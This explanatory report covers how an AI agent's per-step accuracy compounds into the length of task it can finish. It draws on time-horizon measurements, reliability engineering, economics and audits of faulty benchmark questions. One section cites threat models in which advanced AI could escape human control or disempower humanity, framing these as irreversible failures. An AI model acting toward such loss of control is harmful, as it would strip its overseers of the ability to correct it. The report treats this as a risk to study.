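# Per-step reliability and task length: why small gains in an AI agent's accuracy can have large effects

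## The argument and the terms it uses

Per-step reliability is the probability that an AI agent carries out a single action correctly. Suppose two agents attempt a job of 50 steps, all of which must be correct. One agent gets each step right 95% of the time and the other 99% of the time. The first completes the job correctly in about 8% of its attempts (0.95^50) and the second in about 61% (0.99^50). A difference of four percentage points on each step therefore becomes a difference of about 53 points on the whole job.

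In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) set out a version of an argument about AI progress based on this gap between the single step and the whole job. They argue that small gains in accuracy on one step can compound into very large gains in the length of task a model completes, so tests made of short tasks may give a false impression that progress is slowing. People usually use the same arithmetic to argue that errors will pile up and long tasks will fail. Sinha and colleagues cite a 2023 slide deck by the computer scientist Yann LeCun that made similar assumptions and included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive models produce text one piece at a time, each piece depending on those before it). Sinha and colleagues were asking whether further spending on larger models is worth the money, but their reasoning also bears on any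 safety plan that depends on AI advancing gradually.

### Agents, steps and benchmarks

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions and responding to the results. It needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools (e.g., a web browser or a command line), returns the result of each action, and keeps the loop going until the task ends or the budget runs out. An agent's reliability therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, keeps a running record titled *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Before measuring each new model, METR tries it on a small set of practice tasks to choose a suitable scaffold and fix spurious failures.

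A step is one action or operation within a task. Sinha and colleagues give the example of an agent booking a flight. For each available flight, the agent checks the times, the baggage allowance and the airline's reviews. It then applies any discounts and picks a flight by cost and travel time. Ten flights require thirty checks before the agent applies any discounts. Each check involves retrieving a piece of information and combining it with what the agent has already found. The paper separates planning, which is deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying them out. An agent with a good plan can still make an execution error, such as misreading a baggage allowance.

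Safety debates also use "step" for the advance in capability from one AI model, or one version of a model, to its successor, as in "advancing in small steps". This report uses "increment" for that meaning to keep the two separate.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the results, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage of those tasks that a system gets right. How to interpret a score depends on the length of the tasks. The two agents from the 50-step job would score 95% and 99% on a benchmark of single steps, four points apart, but they would be 53 points apart on a benchmark of whole 50-step jobs. A score is also an average, often based on one attempt at each task. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* recommends repeated runs because accuracy from a single run on a fixed benchmark gives too narrow a view of what an agent can do.

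### Time horizons

Percentages of this kind are hard to relate to actual work, so METR describes agents by the length of task they can handle. An agent's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for a task that METR predicts the agent will complete with a stated probability, usually 50%.

METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the human time for each task. For the remaining tasks, it relies on expert estimates or on times from quality checks. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude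 Opus 4.6 in March, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, put the leading models of November at about a human working week.

A time horizon of 10 hours means that the agent has about an even chance of completing tasks that would take a human expert 10 hours, not that the agent runs for 10 hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed, partly because they write code faster and partly because they take fewer actions. They look up less and often write in one go what a person would write in several drafts. An agent can also run for a long time without doing a long task. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes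 a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

The 50% success rate at an agent's time horizon is an average over tasks it always completes, tasks it always fails, and tasks it sometimes completes. METR gives the example of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

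The figure is also specific to certain kinds of work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained, so the right human comparison is a new hire or a freelancer who does not know the project. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind the original time horizon work reported that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks because of weaknesses such as poor perception.

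Sinha and colleagues use a measure with a confusingly similar name, horizon length, which is the number of steps a model can complete in a row without a mistake, with a stated probability. At a probability of 50%, the agent with 95% per-step reliability has a horizon length of about 13 steps, and the agent with 99% has one of about 68. Time horizons are measured in human hours, which can't be converted into steps at a fixed rate because agents and people take different numbers of actions over the same task.

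### Why the size of an increment matters

The size of an increment matters for safety because some failures of advanced AI might not allow a second attempt. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's curse of oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), gives the example of the Viking 1 lander on Mars, which could accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 its engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and after that no correction could reach the lander. With AI, the irreversible failure would be the loss of human control, or of humanity itself. Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, ties the "first critical try" to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. One proposed remedy is to advance in increments small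 enough that each new model is a test people survive, and to learn from what goes wrong before building the next. Yudkowsky doubts that lessons from systems too weak to be lethal will carry over to systems that are strong enough. More basically, the remedy requires someone to be able to tell whether an increment is small. Anyone who judges this by benchmark scores may be badly wrong, because a gain of four points on a benchmark can go with a nearly eightfold rise in the number of finished jobs.

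### The argument in premises

In full, the argument has five premises.

1. A long task succeeds only if every step in it succeeds.
2. Steps succeed independently of one another and at a constant rate.
3. The length of task that an agent completes at a fixed success rate therefore grows as its error rate shrinks.
4. Benchmark scores reflect per-step reliability.
5. Some uses of AI become possible only when agents finish tasks of a given length reliably.

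Conclusion: an increment that looks small on a benchmark can be large in what the system does unattended.

If every step has to succeed, one misread baggage allowance ruins the flight-booking agent's work, even if the agent could have reread the page. Sinha and colleagues state this as the assumption that a model does not correct itself. Independence means that a mistake on the fourth flight does not change the chance of a mistake on the fifth. A constant rate means that the agent is as likely to get the thirtieth check right as the first, however much text has built up in between. The paper adopts these assumptions only to illustrate the mathematics, and its experiments then examine how models behave without them.

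If every step must succeed, and steps succeed independently at a constant rate, the growth in task length follows mathematically. The exact relation is a ratio of logarithms, but at high reliability, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon length. Going from 95% to 99% accuracy per step cuts errors to a fifth and raises the horizon length about fivefold, from 13 steps to 68.

Developers publish benchmark scores but seldom per-step error rates, so the argument has to assume that a higher score reflects fewer errors on individual steps. Sinha and colleagues make this connection through question-answering benchmarks, which they regard as collections of short tasks. Horizon length climbs steeply once single-step accuracy passes about 80%, and they point out that the leading models already score above that level on many such benchmarks. On this reading, the last few points on a nearly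 solved test have the largest effect on long tasks, although they look least impressive on a chart.

The last premise concerns how agents are used. If an agent finishes 61% of its jobs, someone still has to find and repair the other 39%. According to the note from METR, some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify. Under the first two premises, reaching 98% on a 50-step job requires an agent that makes roughly one error in every 2,500 steps. The agent with 99% per-step reliability makes 25. If enough uses have such a threshold, an improvement that takes agents past it lets people hand over more work entirely, while an equal improvement that falls short mostly makes a supervised tool more convenient.

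The conclusion is that a gain that looks small can have large effects, not that it always or usually does. Even this limited claim depends on several premises, which need different kinds of evidence. Experiments can show whether accuracy holds steady over a long run and whether agents correct their own mistakes. The value of a benchmark point depends on how the benchmark is built. Whether unattended use has thresholds depends partly on the people and firms who decide what to delegate. Each premise therefore needs to be tested separately, beginning with the arithmetic.

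## How per-step success sets the length of task an agent can finish

If an agent performs each step correctly with probability p, and the outcome of one step does not affect the next, it gets two steps right with probability p × p and n steps right with probability p^n. To find the longest task it can complete at a chosen success rate s, set p^H equal to s and solve for H, the horizon length. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore:

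H = ln(s) / ln(p)

This is Proposition 1 in the paper by Sinha and colleagues. When errors are rare, ln(p) is very close to −(1 − p), so the formula simplifies to −ln(s) / (1 − p). For a success rate of 50%, −ln(s) is about 0.69, so the horizon length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. At an error rate of 1%, this shortcut gives 69.3 steps and the exact formula gives 69.0. At 10%, the shortcut is about 5% too high.

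| Per-step reliability | Errors per 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 95% | 50 | 13.5 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 10 | 69 | 22 | 1.0 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 | 223 | 10 |

A value below 1 means the agent can't complete even one step at that success rate. Rounding down gives the earlier figures of 13 and 68 steps. Sinha and colleagues round up because they define the horizon length as the first step at which the success rate drops below s.

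When errors are rare, an agent has an even chance of finishing a task without a mistake if the task is long enough to produce 0.69 mistakes on average. At one mistake per hundred steps that takes 69 steps, and at one per thousand it takes 693. An 80% chance of success requires an average of only 0.22 mistakes, and a 99% chance requires 0.01, so the 80% horizon is always a little under a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a sixty-ninth of it. Someone who will accept at most one failure in a hundred can give the best agent in the table only 10 steps at a time, although it has an even chance of completing 693.

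### Where an improvement falls

People usually report progress in percentage points, but in this formula the same gain in points lengthens the horizon more when reliability is already high. Raising per-step reliability from 80% to 84% lengthens the 50% horizon by 28%, from 3.1 steps to 4.0. Raising it from 95% to 99%, also four points, makes the horizon 5.1 times as long, because it removes four fifths of the agent's errors instead of one fifth.

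Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can finish. This rule is almost exact once errors are below 5%, and slightly conservative at low reliability, where cutting errors from 20% to 10% multiplies the length by 2.1. It holds for any target success rate. The tasks an agent can finish 99% of the time are much shorter than those it can finish 50% of the time, but the same improvement in the agent multiplies both lengths by the same factor.

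Sinha and colleagues describe this effect using the slope of the curve. When per-step accuracy p is close to 1, a small improvement adds about 0.69 / (1 − p)² times its size in steps. Because the error rate is squared, an agent with a tenth of the error rate gains about a hundred times as many steps from the same small rise in accuracy. A rise of a tenth of a percentage point adds less than a fiftieth of a step for an agent at 80% accuracy and nearly eight steps for an agent at 99%.

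The formula has no accuracy threshold, although on an ordinary chart the curve climbs steeply beyond 80%, as Sinha and colleagues observe. Halving the error rate multiplies the task length by about the same factor at any starting accuracy, but it requires a gain of ten percentage points for an agent at 80% and half a point for an agent at 99%.

A large relative gain in success rate can still leave an agent useless. On a 50-step job, raising per-step success from 80% to 84% multiplies the number of successful attempts by about 11, while raising it from 95% to 99% multiplies that number by nearly 8. But the agent at 80% completes the job only about once in 70,000 attempts, and the agent at 84% about once in 6,100. Horizon length avoids this problem because it holds the success rate fixed and measures how long a task the agent can complete at that rate.

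### Hyperbolic growth and exponential growth

Sinha and colleagues refer to "exponential improvements" in task length in their abstract, but in their analysis they describe horizon length as growing hyperbolically with step accuracy. The two terms describe growth relative to different variables.

As accuracy rises, horizon length follows a hyperbola, equal to a constant divided by the gap between accuracy and 100%. The horizon therefore grows without limit as the gap shrinks to zero, whereas an exponential curve would still have a finite value at 100%. If the growth were exponential, equal gains in accuracy would always multiply the horizon by the same factor, but a four-point gain multiplies it by 1.28 at one accuracy level and by 5.1 at another.

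How fast the horizon grows over time depends on how fast the error rate falls. If developers halve the error rate every year, the horizon doubles every year, which is exponential growth. Sinha and colleagues calculate the per-step accuracy an agent would need to sustain this. If the 50% horizon starts at one step and doubles in each period, accuracy after t periods has to be 2^(−1/2^t). It rises from 50% to 70.7%, 84.1%, 91.7% and 95.8% as the horizon goes from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16. The tenth doubling, from 512 steps to 1,024, requires a rise in accuracy of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Anyone who followed only the accuracy would conclude that progress had almost stopped, which is the "illusion of diminishing returns" in the paper's title.

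The calculation shows that task length can grow exponentially while accuracy flattens, but flattening accuracy isn't by itself a sign of exponential growth, because accuracy can also flatten when task length grows more slowly or stops growing. Suppose an agent's error rate over five successive years is 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and 0.625%. Its 50% horizon goes from about 7 steps to 111, roughly doubling each year. Now suppose the error rate is 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and 2%. Accuracy still rises by less each year and ends at 98%, and on a chart the two histories would look much alike. But the horizon grows by only about seven steps a year, from 7 to 34. If the error rate then settles at 2%, the returns really have diminished, and the horizon never passes 34 steps however long developers keep working.

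The argument therefore assumes that error keeps falling by a steady proportion. Sinha and colleagues support this by pointing to METR's time horizons, which had been doubling about every seven months. They infer the per-step accuracy that would produce this doubling, rather than measuring the models' per-step accuracy on METR's tasks. They also treat a trend in how long tasks take humans as a trend in the number of steps. The trend is good evidence that agents were completing longer tasks, but weaker evidence that falling per-step error was the reason.

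### What would slow the cuts in error

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why the error rate might fall by steady proportions. The explanation starts from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one). Loss falls as a power law in compute, the amount of calculation used in training, so multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts loss by the same proportion. Loss is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. If an operation takes T tokens and all of them must be right, it succeeds with probability e^(−loss × T), which is p^n applied to tokens instead of steps. When errors are small, the error rate is about loss × T, so halving the error rate means halving the loss.

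Using a standard published scaling law, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute lengthens the tasks an agent can finish by only about 43%, and moving from 99% to 99.9% reliability would take about three million times as much compute. They say task length has still grown exponentially because developers have increased compute exponentially.

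Taken literally, the numbers in that account are hard to reconcile. If halving the error rate takes 90 times as much compute, doubling task length every seven months would require compute to grow more than two-thousandfold every year. Developers have not expanded it at anything like that rate, even allowing for more efficient hardware and algorithms. Either much of the fall in errors came from other sources, or something besides lower per-step error helped agents finish longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues mention one possible explanation, that developers can now train models by rewarding success on a task, where earlier they depended on human demonstrations. So the figure of 90 is better read as the increase in compute needed to halve errors through larger-scale pre-training alone (the initial training on large amounts of text) than as a forecast of what the next doubling of task length will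 require.

Still, the account helps identify what would slow progress, and the simplest cause is a shortage of money. Fogelson and colleagues note that exponential growth in compute can continue only if revenue grows fast enough to pay for it, as it has so far. Suppose that developers instead added the same amount of compute each year. If halving the per-step error rate takes 90 times as much compute, the horizon would double when total compute reached 90 times its starting level, and would double again only at 8,100 times. New methods could offset some of this slowdown. Fogelson and colleagues cite work finding that algorithmic improvements have often helped large models more than small ones, which reduces the compute needed for each halving.

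Another possible cause is a floor under the error rate. The power law covers only the part of the loss that more training can remove. If a customer's instructions are ambiguous or a database contains a wrong entry, a better model may still take the wrong action. For example, an agent that makes one avoidable error in every 100 steps and one unavoidable error in every 200 has a 50% horizon of 46 steps. Halving the avoidable error rate three times raises the horizon to 69, then 92, then 111 steps, but further halvings can never raise it past 138. Each halving lengthens the horizon by a smaller proportion than the last.

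Errors may also be concentrated in a few hard steps. The chance of finishing a task is the product of the success probabilities of its steps, so the least reliable steps lower it most. Suppose a 50-step job has 45 easy steps, each of which an agent fails 0.1% of the time, and 5 hard steps, each of which it fails 5% of the time. The agent completes the job 74% of the time. Making the easy steps perfect raises that to 77%, while halving the errors on the hard steps raises it to 84%. Either change would raise average accuracy, so we can't tell from the average alone how much longer a task the agent could finish.

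### Rockets, workers and language models

Engineers used the product rule decades before anyone applied it to AI. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, trace it to the German V-1 missile of the Second World War. The first ten V-1s all exploded on the launch pad or came down in the English Channel, although their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, whom Høyland and Rausand describe as a mathematician called in to advise, worked out that if a system functions only when every component functions, its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities. Engineers now call this Lusser's law. A rocket with 10,000 essential parts, each 99.99% reliable, would work about 37% of the time.

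In *Lusser's Law*, an article in The American Spectator, the journalist Reid Collins gives Lusser a larger role and describes him as the engineer of the V-1. Collins interviewed Lusser in the mid-1950s, when he was head of reliability at the rocket centre in Huntsville, Alabama. Lusser told him that people would never reach the Moon because too much could go wrong. Lusser died in January 1969, six months before the first landing.

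Lusser's law gave him the reliability that the parts would need. He concluded that engineers could not reach it, but that was his own judgement and did not follow from the law. According to Høyland and Rausand, Americans responded to unreliable systems by demanding better materials and designs for individual components, and the systems did become more reliable. For the rocket with 10,000 parts, cutting each part's failure rate from one in ten thousand to one in a million raises the chance of success from 37% to 99%. His worry was not foolish, though. Collins wrote after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the second of the five shuttles to be destroyed.

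Economics has a version of the rule named after the part that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunction. In Kremer (1993), *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, production consists of n tasks, and output depends on the workers' skills multiplied together. A worker's skill, q, is the average share of the product's value that is kept when that worker does a task. Small differences in skill, multiplied across many tasks, can therefore produce large differences in output and wages. Kremer argued that this could help explain why American income per person was twenty times that of Bangladesh.

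In this theory, a skill of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins the product 5% of the time or one who always takes 5% off its value. Either way, 50 such tasks leave about 8% of the value on average. Errors can therefore compound even if none of them ruins the product, as long as each takes a proportional share of the remaining value. Similarly, an agent writing a report might never make a mistake that ruins it and still hand over something of little value.

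Kremer also showed that more skilled workers will take on processes with more tasks. This is close to the claim about horizon length, except that firms choose the length of the process to suit their workers. If people do the same with AI, better agents will get longer jobs, and their success rate may hardly rise. In a variant where tasks are done in sequence, the most skilled workers do the last ones, because a late mistake destroys more finished work. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure before he did the face and hands. The formula p^n counts an error at step 2 and an error at step 49 as the same failure, although the later one wastes far more work.

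*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) applies similar reasoning to firms that use AI for some steps of a process and people for others. In its model, a firm may give AI a step that a person does better if AI also does the steps before and after it. The gain from automation therefore depends on both how many steps suit AI and whether those steps are next to each other. The returns to better AI in this model can rise and fall as its quality improves, so a smooth rise in horizon length might affect the economy unevenly.

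The best-known use of the rule in AI is Yann LeCun's argument that language models are doomed. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a slide of the argument for a March 2023 debate at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* A later version of the slide, from LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, shows every possible sequence of tokens as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and proposed systems that plan their actions using a learned model of the world.

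This is Lusser's law with tokens as the components, and it also assumes that errors are independent. The 2024 slide didn't state that assumption, but LeCun had added the words "assuming independence of errors" by September 2025, when he repeated the argument at a seminar (PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*). He still held to the conclusion in April 2026, when he told an audience that large language models are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

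### Why the equation supports opposite forecasts

LeCun's argument holds the error rate fixed and lets the task grow longer, so the chance of a flawless result falls towards zero for any error rate above zero. Sinha and colleagues instead fix the success rate for the whole task, and the length an agent can finish then grows without limit as the error rate shrinks towards zero. Both conclusions are true. In practice, developers reduce the error rate while users ask for longer work. The success rate then depends on the error rate multiplied by the task length, which gives the expected number of errors over the whole task. If users double the length of their tasks each time developers halve the error rate, the success rate stays about the same.

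On a 1,000-step job, an agent with a 1% error rate per step succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, and LeCun's pessimism looks justified. At 0.1% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 0.01% about 90%. To go from 10% success to 90%, an agent has to cut its error rate by a factor of about 22, or between four and five halvings. So even if the formula is right, the change is not abrupt, and an agent can go through several rounds of improvement while succeeding only some of the time.

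People judge the doubling rule differently depending on how hard they expect it to be to halve the error rate. The essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a forum commenter, Razied, who agreed with LeCun. Razied called halving the error rate "a truly outstanding feat" and objected that it "merely doubles" the length of coherent text. Sinha and colleagues treat the same doubling as a reason to keep investing. Razied's view is reasonable if each halving takes exceptional effort, but if developers can achieve ten in a row, tasks become about a thousand times longer, and "merely" understates the gain. The equation can't settle this because it doesn't account for how difficult the next halving will be.

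People can also value the same improvement differently. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One has to check the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct each time. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so new models eventually make little difference to this engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish with a tolerable chance of error, and the length of that task has no upper limit. The two engineers could use the same agents for years and disagree about whether progress had stalled, without either being wrong.

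Agents may not follow the equation at all. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumption that errors occur independently, at a constant rate, and cannot be repaired. Miranda proposes fitting p^n to the success rates of real systems at different lengths, alongside a rival model in which a system that has made an error has some chance of recovering at each step. If the rival model fits better, the equation is still correct as mathematics but does not describe the systems people are using.

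## What counts as a step, and what a benchmark point is worth

Fitting p^n to a real agent requires a value for n, which depends on what counts as a step. Researchers have chosen very different units. LeCun counts tokens. Someone reading an agent's log would more naturally count tool calls, such as web searches or commands. Sinha and colleagues separate steps from turns, where a turn is one exchange with the model and may require several steps. In their experiments, a model receives some words, looks up the number assigned to each, and adds it to a running total. They count each word as one step, but looking up and adding could equally count as two, and the models were much more accurate at either operation alone. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study based on a website of mathematical programming puzzles, tests a formula in which the chance of success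 decays exponentially with human working time, so a minute of human work takes the place of a step.

What we count as a step changes how large an improvement looks. If we split each step into ten equal parts, the agent that gets 95% of its steps right must get each part right 99.49% of the time (the tenth root of 0.95), and the agent that gets 99% right must get each part right 99.90% of the time. The gap shrinks from four percentage points to 0.41, although neither agent behaves differently. If we instead count ten steps as one, the agents score 60% and 90%, and the gap is 30 points.

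The ratio of the logarithms is the same in all three cases. Splitting a step into ten parts divides both ln(0.95) and ln(0.99) by ten, so their ratio is still 5.1. The agents' 50% horizons become 135 and 690 parts instead of 13.5 and 69 steps, but the tasks are the same length. A four-point gain in per-step accuracy therefore means little unless the step is defined, whereas the 5.1-fold gain in task length is the same however the task is divided into steps.

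This works only if we divide both agents' work in the same way, because error rates per action can mislead when the actions differ in size. Suppose an older agent writes a program in 100 small edits and gets each right 99.5% of the time, while a newer one writes it in 20 large edits and gets each right 98.5% of the time. The newer agent is less reliable per edit but finishes the program 74% of the time, against 61% for the older one.

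### Which tasks compound

Deciding where one task ends and the next begins raises a similar problem. METR requires a task to be a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. This rules out a set of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, as well as a search through ten million words of text for scattered facts. METR's January 2026 note describes the time horizon as a measure of "serial human labor", meaning work whose parts have to be done one after another.

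Suppose an agent solves each of the thousand problems with probability 99%. It will get about 990 right but will almost never get all of them right. A teacher who wants worked answers for a textbook can use the 990, and the error rate stays at 1% however many problems there are. But a mathematician whose proof depends on all thousand cases needs every one to be right, and p^n is the probability of that. Errors therefore compound only when someone needs every part to be right.

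METR's rule depends on whether people could share out the work, which is slightly different from whether one mistake spoils the result. The two tests usually agree, because a part that builds on earlier parts tends to inherit their mistakes. But separate factories can make a rocket's 10,000 parts at the same time, and one bad part still destroys the rocket. Similarly, ten people could compute the running total used by Sinha and colleagues by each adding up a tenth of the numbers and then combining their subtotals. METR would probably not call that a long task, yet one wrong number spoils the answer. By contrast, the author of a long report may have to write it in order, but several wrong sentences need not ruin it.

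An agent might therefore complete thousands of arithmetic steps correctly and still do badly at a day of debugging, where it has to work out each step from the results of the one before.

### Minutes of human work

METR measures task length in human time instead of steps, but minutes are an uneven unit too. Its usual curve assumes that each doubling of human time cuts an agent's odds of success by the same factor, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from one hour to two. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult tasks of each length were for AI, with one flexible curve shared by all the systems.

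The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A system whose time horizon rose from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The flat stretch is hard to reconcile with the idea that each human minute adds the same number of steps. If it did, an agent that completed 90% of two-minute tasks would complete only about 21% of thirty-minute tasks (0.9^15). People may spend some of the extra minutes reading and typing, which give an AI system few extra chances to fail.

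Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on groups of related tasks they had left out of the fitting. Their best estimates predicted success better than the version of METR's method they used for comparison on all twelve measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. But their result weakens any forecast that assumes equal multiples will keep representing equal gains. Their tasks went up to about 30 hours, and they point out the curve could flatten or steepen again beyond that.

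It's also uncertain how many minutes a task takes. Lewis (2026) reports in *General capability* that METR found its own engineers completed tasks from maintaining METR's code about ten times faster than the professionals it hired. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The error cancels out of the doubling time, as with the split steps, because if every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the ratios between them stay the same. It wouldn't cancel if it depended on the length of the task, for instance if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for that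 and has asked METR for the data.

### From benchmark scores to task length

The argument's fourth premise is that benchmark scores reflect per-step reliability. In the simplest case, every item on a benchmark needs m steps and a model has to get all of them right, so its score is S = p^m. Taking logarithms gives ln(p) = ln(S) / m, and putting that into the formula for horizon length gives:

H = m × ln(s) / ln(S)

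When the score rises from S₁ to S₂, the horizon grows by a factor of ln(S₁) / ln(S₂). The number of steps per item, m, cancels out, so we don't need it to convert a rise in score into a multiple of task length. The last two columns of the table show what happens when 2% of items are impossible to answer correctly.

| True rise in score | Horizon grows by a factor of | Score with 2% unsolvable items | Factor this suggests |
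|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 1.36 | 49.0% to 58.8% | 1.34 |
| 70% to 80% | 1.60 | 68.6% to 78.4% | 1.55 |
| 90% to 95% | 2.05 | 88.2% to 93.1% | 1.76 |
| 95% to 99% | 5.10 | 93.1% to 97.0% | 2.36 |

An extra benchmark point lengthens the horizon least, by less than 3%, when the score is around 37%. Going from 90% to 91% lengthens it by 12%, and going from 98% to 99% doubles it. Calculating the horizon in steps requires m, the number of steps per item. A model that scores 60% has a 50% horizon 1.36 times as long as the benchmark's items, which is about 7 steps if each item takes 5 and about 27 if each takes 20.

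Real benchmarks mix short items with long ones, which makes the formula underestimate the gain in horizon. Suppose half the items need one step and half need 100. If per-step reliability rises from 99% to 99.5%, the horizon doubles, but the score rises from 67.8% to 80.0%. The formula converts that rise into a factor of only 1.75. As long as the steps are equally reliable and independent, mixing lengths can only lower the estimate.

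METR's own suite is an extreme case because its tasks range from a few seconds to many hours. Lewis finds that each 6-point rise in score on it has corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. On a benchmark of equal-length items, a rise from 50% to 56% would mean a horizon only 1.2 times as long. The two differ because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly across doublings in length, so each doubling of the horizon brings a similar number of new tasks within reach and raises the score by a similar amount. What a point is worth therefore depends on the task lengths the benchmark's builders chose. Lewis concludes that scores can usually be used to rank models but not to measure how far apart they are, since a small rise in score could be a giant leap in capability or the opposite.

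The formula also assumes that every failure is random, but models fail some items on every attempt. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were either all successes or all failures, while METR's usual kind of fit would predict about 60%.

### Faulty questions at the top of the scale

A benchmark point is worth most near 100%, but faulty questions also distort results most there. As the table shows, 2% of unsolvable items barely affect the middle of the scale, but when a model's true accuracy rises from 95% to 99%, they cut the apparent gain in horizon from 5.1 times to 2.4 times. A perfect model would score 98% on such a test. If the items were single steps, it would seem to have a horizon of 34 steps.

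Correcting a score for faulty items requires knowing almost exactly how many there are. A score of 97.0% means a true score of 98.0% if 1% of items are unsolvable, 99.0% if 2% are, and 99.5% if 2.5% are. Those true scores correspond to horizons of about 34, 69 and 140 items, so a difference of half a percentage point in the share of unsolvable items can double the estimated horizon. Chance adds more uncertainty, since three errors on a flawless 300-item test are compatible with a true error rate anywhere between 0.2% and 2.9%.

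Faulty benchmark questions are common enough to matter. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked samples from fifteen older benchmarks that the field regarded as nearly solved. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong. They estimated that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had errors, at a time when leading models scored about 95% on it. In the reading comprehension sets, they found problems with up to 30% of examples. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, faulty questions and answers accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

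A score of 95% on GSM8K could therefore have come from a model that made many real mistakes or from one that made hardly any. Sinha and colleagues cite this same paper to support their observation that leading models exceed 80% on many question-answering benchmarks. That is correct, but the paper is also good evidence against inferring horizon lengths from the last few points of a score. Vendrow and colleagues add that developers usually retire a benchmark once scores level off at 90% to 95%, so the field tends to stop measuring at about the point where further gains would most increase the length of tasks a model can complete.

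More recent audits have found the same trouble in harder tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six physics benchmarks. Of 308 apparent errors, the reviewers attributed 19 to the model, 95 to the grading, and 194 to the question or its reference answer. That probably overstates how common faults are, because on four of the benchmarks they reviewed only questions on which the graders had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Still, the effect on scores was large. On PHYBench, the automatic grader gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 26.5% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%. After the reviewers regraded the answers and dropped flawed questions, the scores were 90.2% and 89.9%. Using the original scores, the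 conversion formula would have given Gemini a horizon 1.7 times as long as GPT-5.6-Sol's, although their corrected scores were nearly equal.

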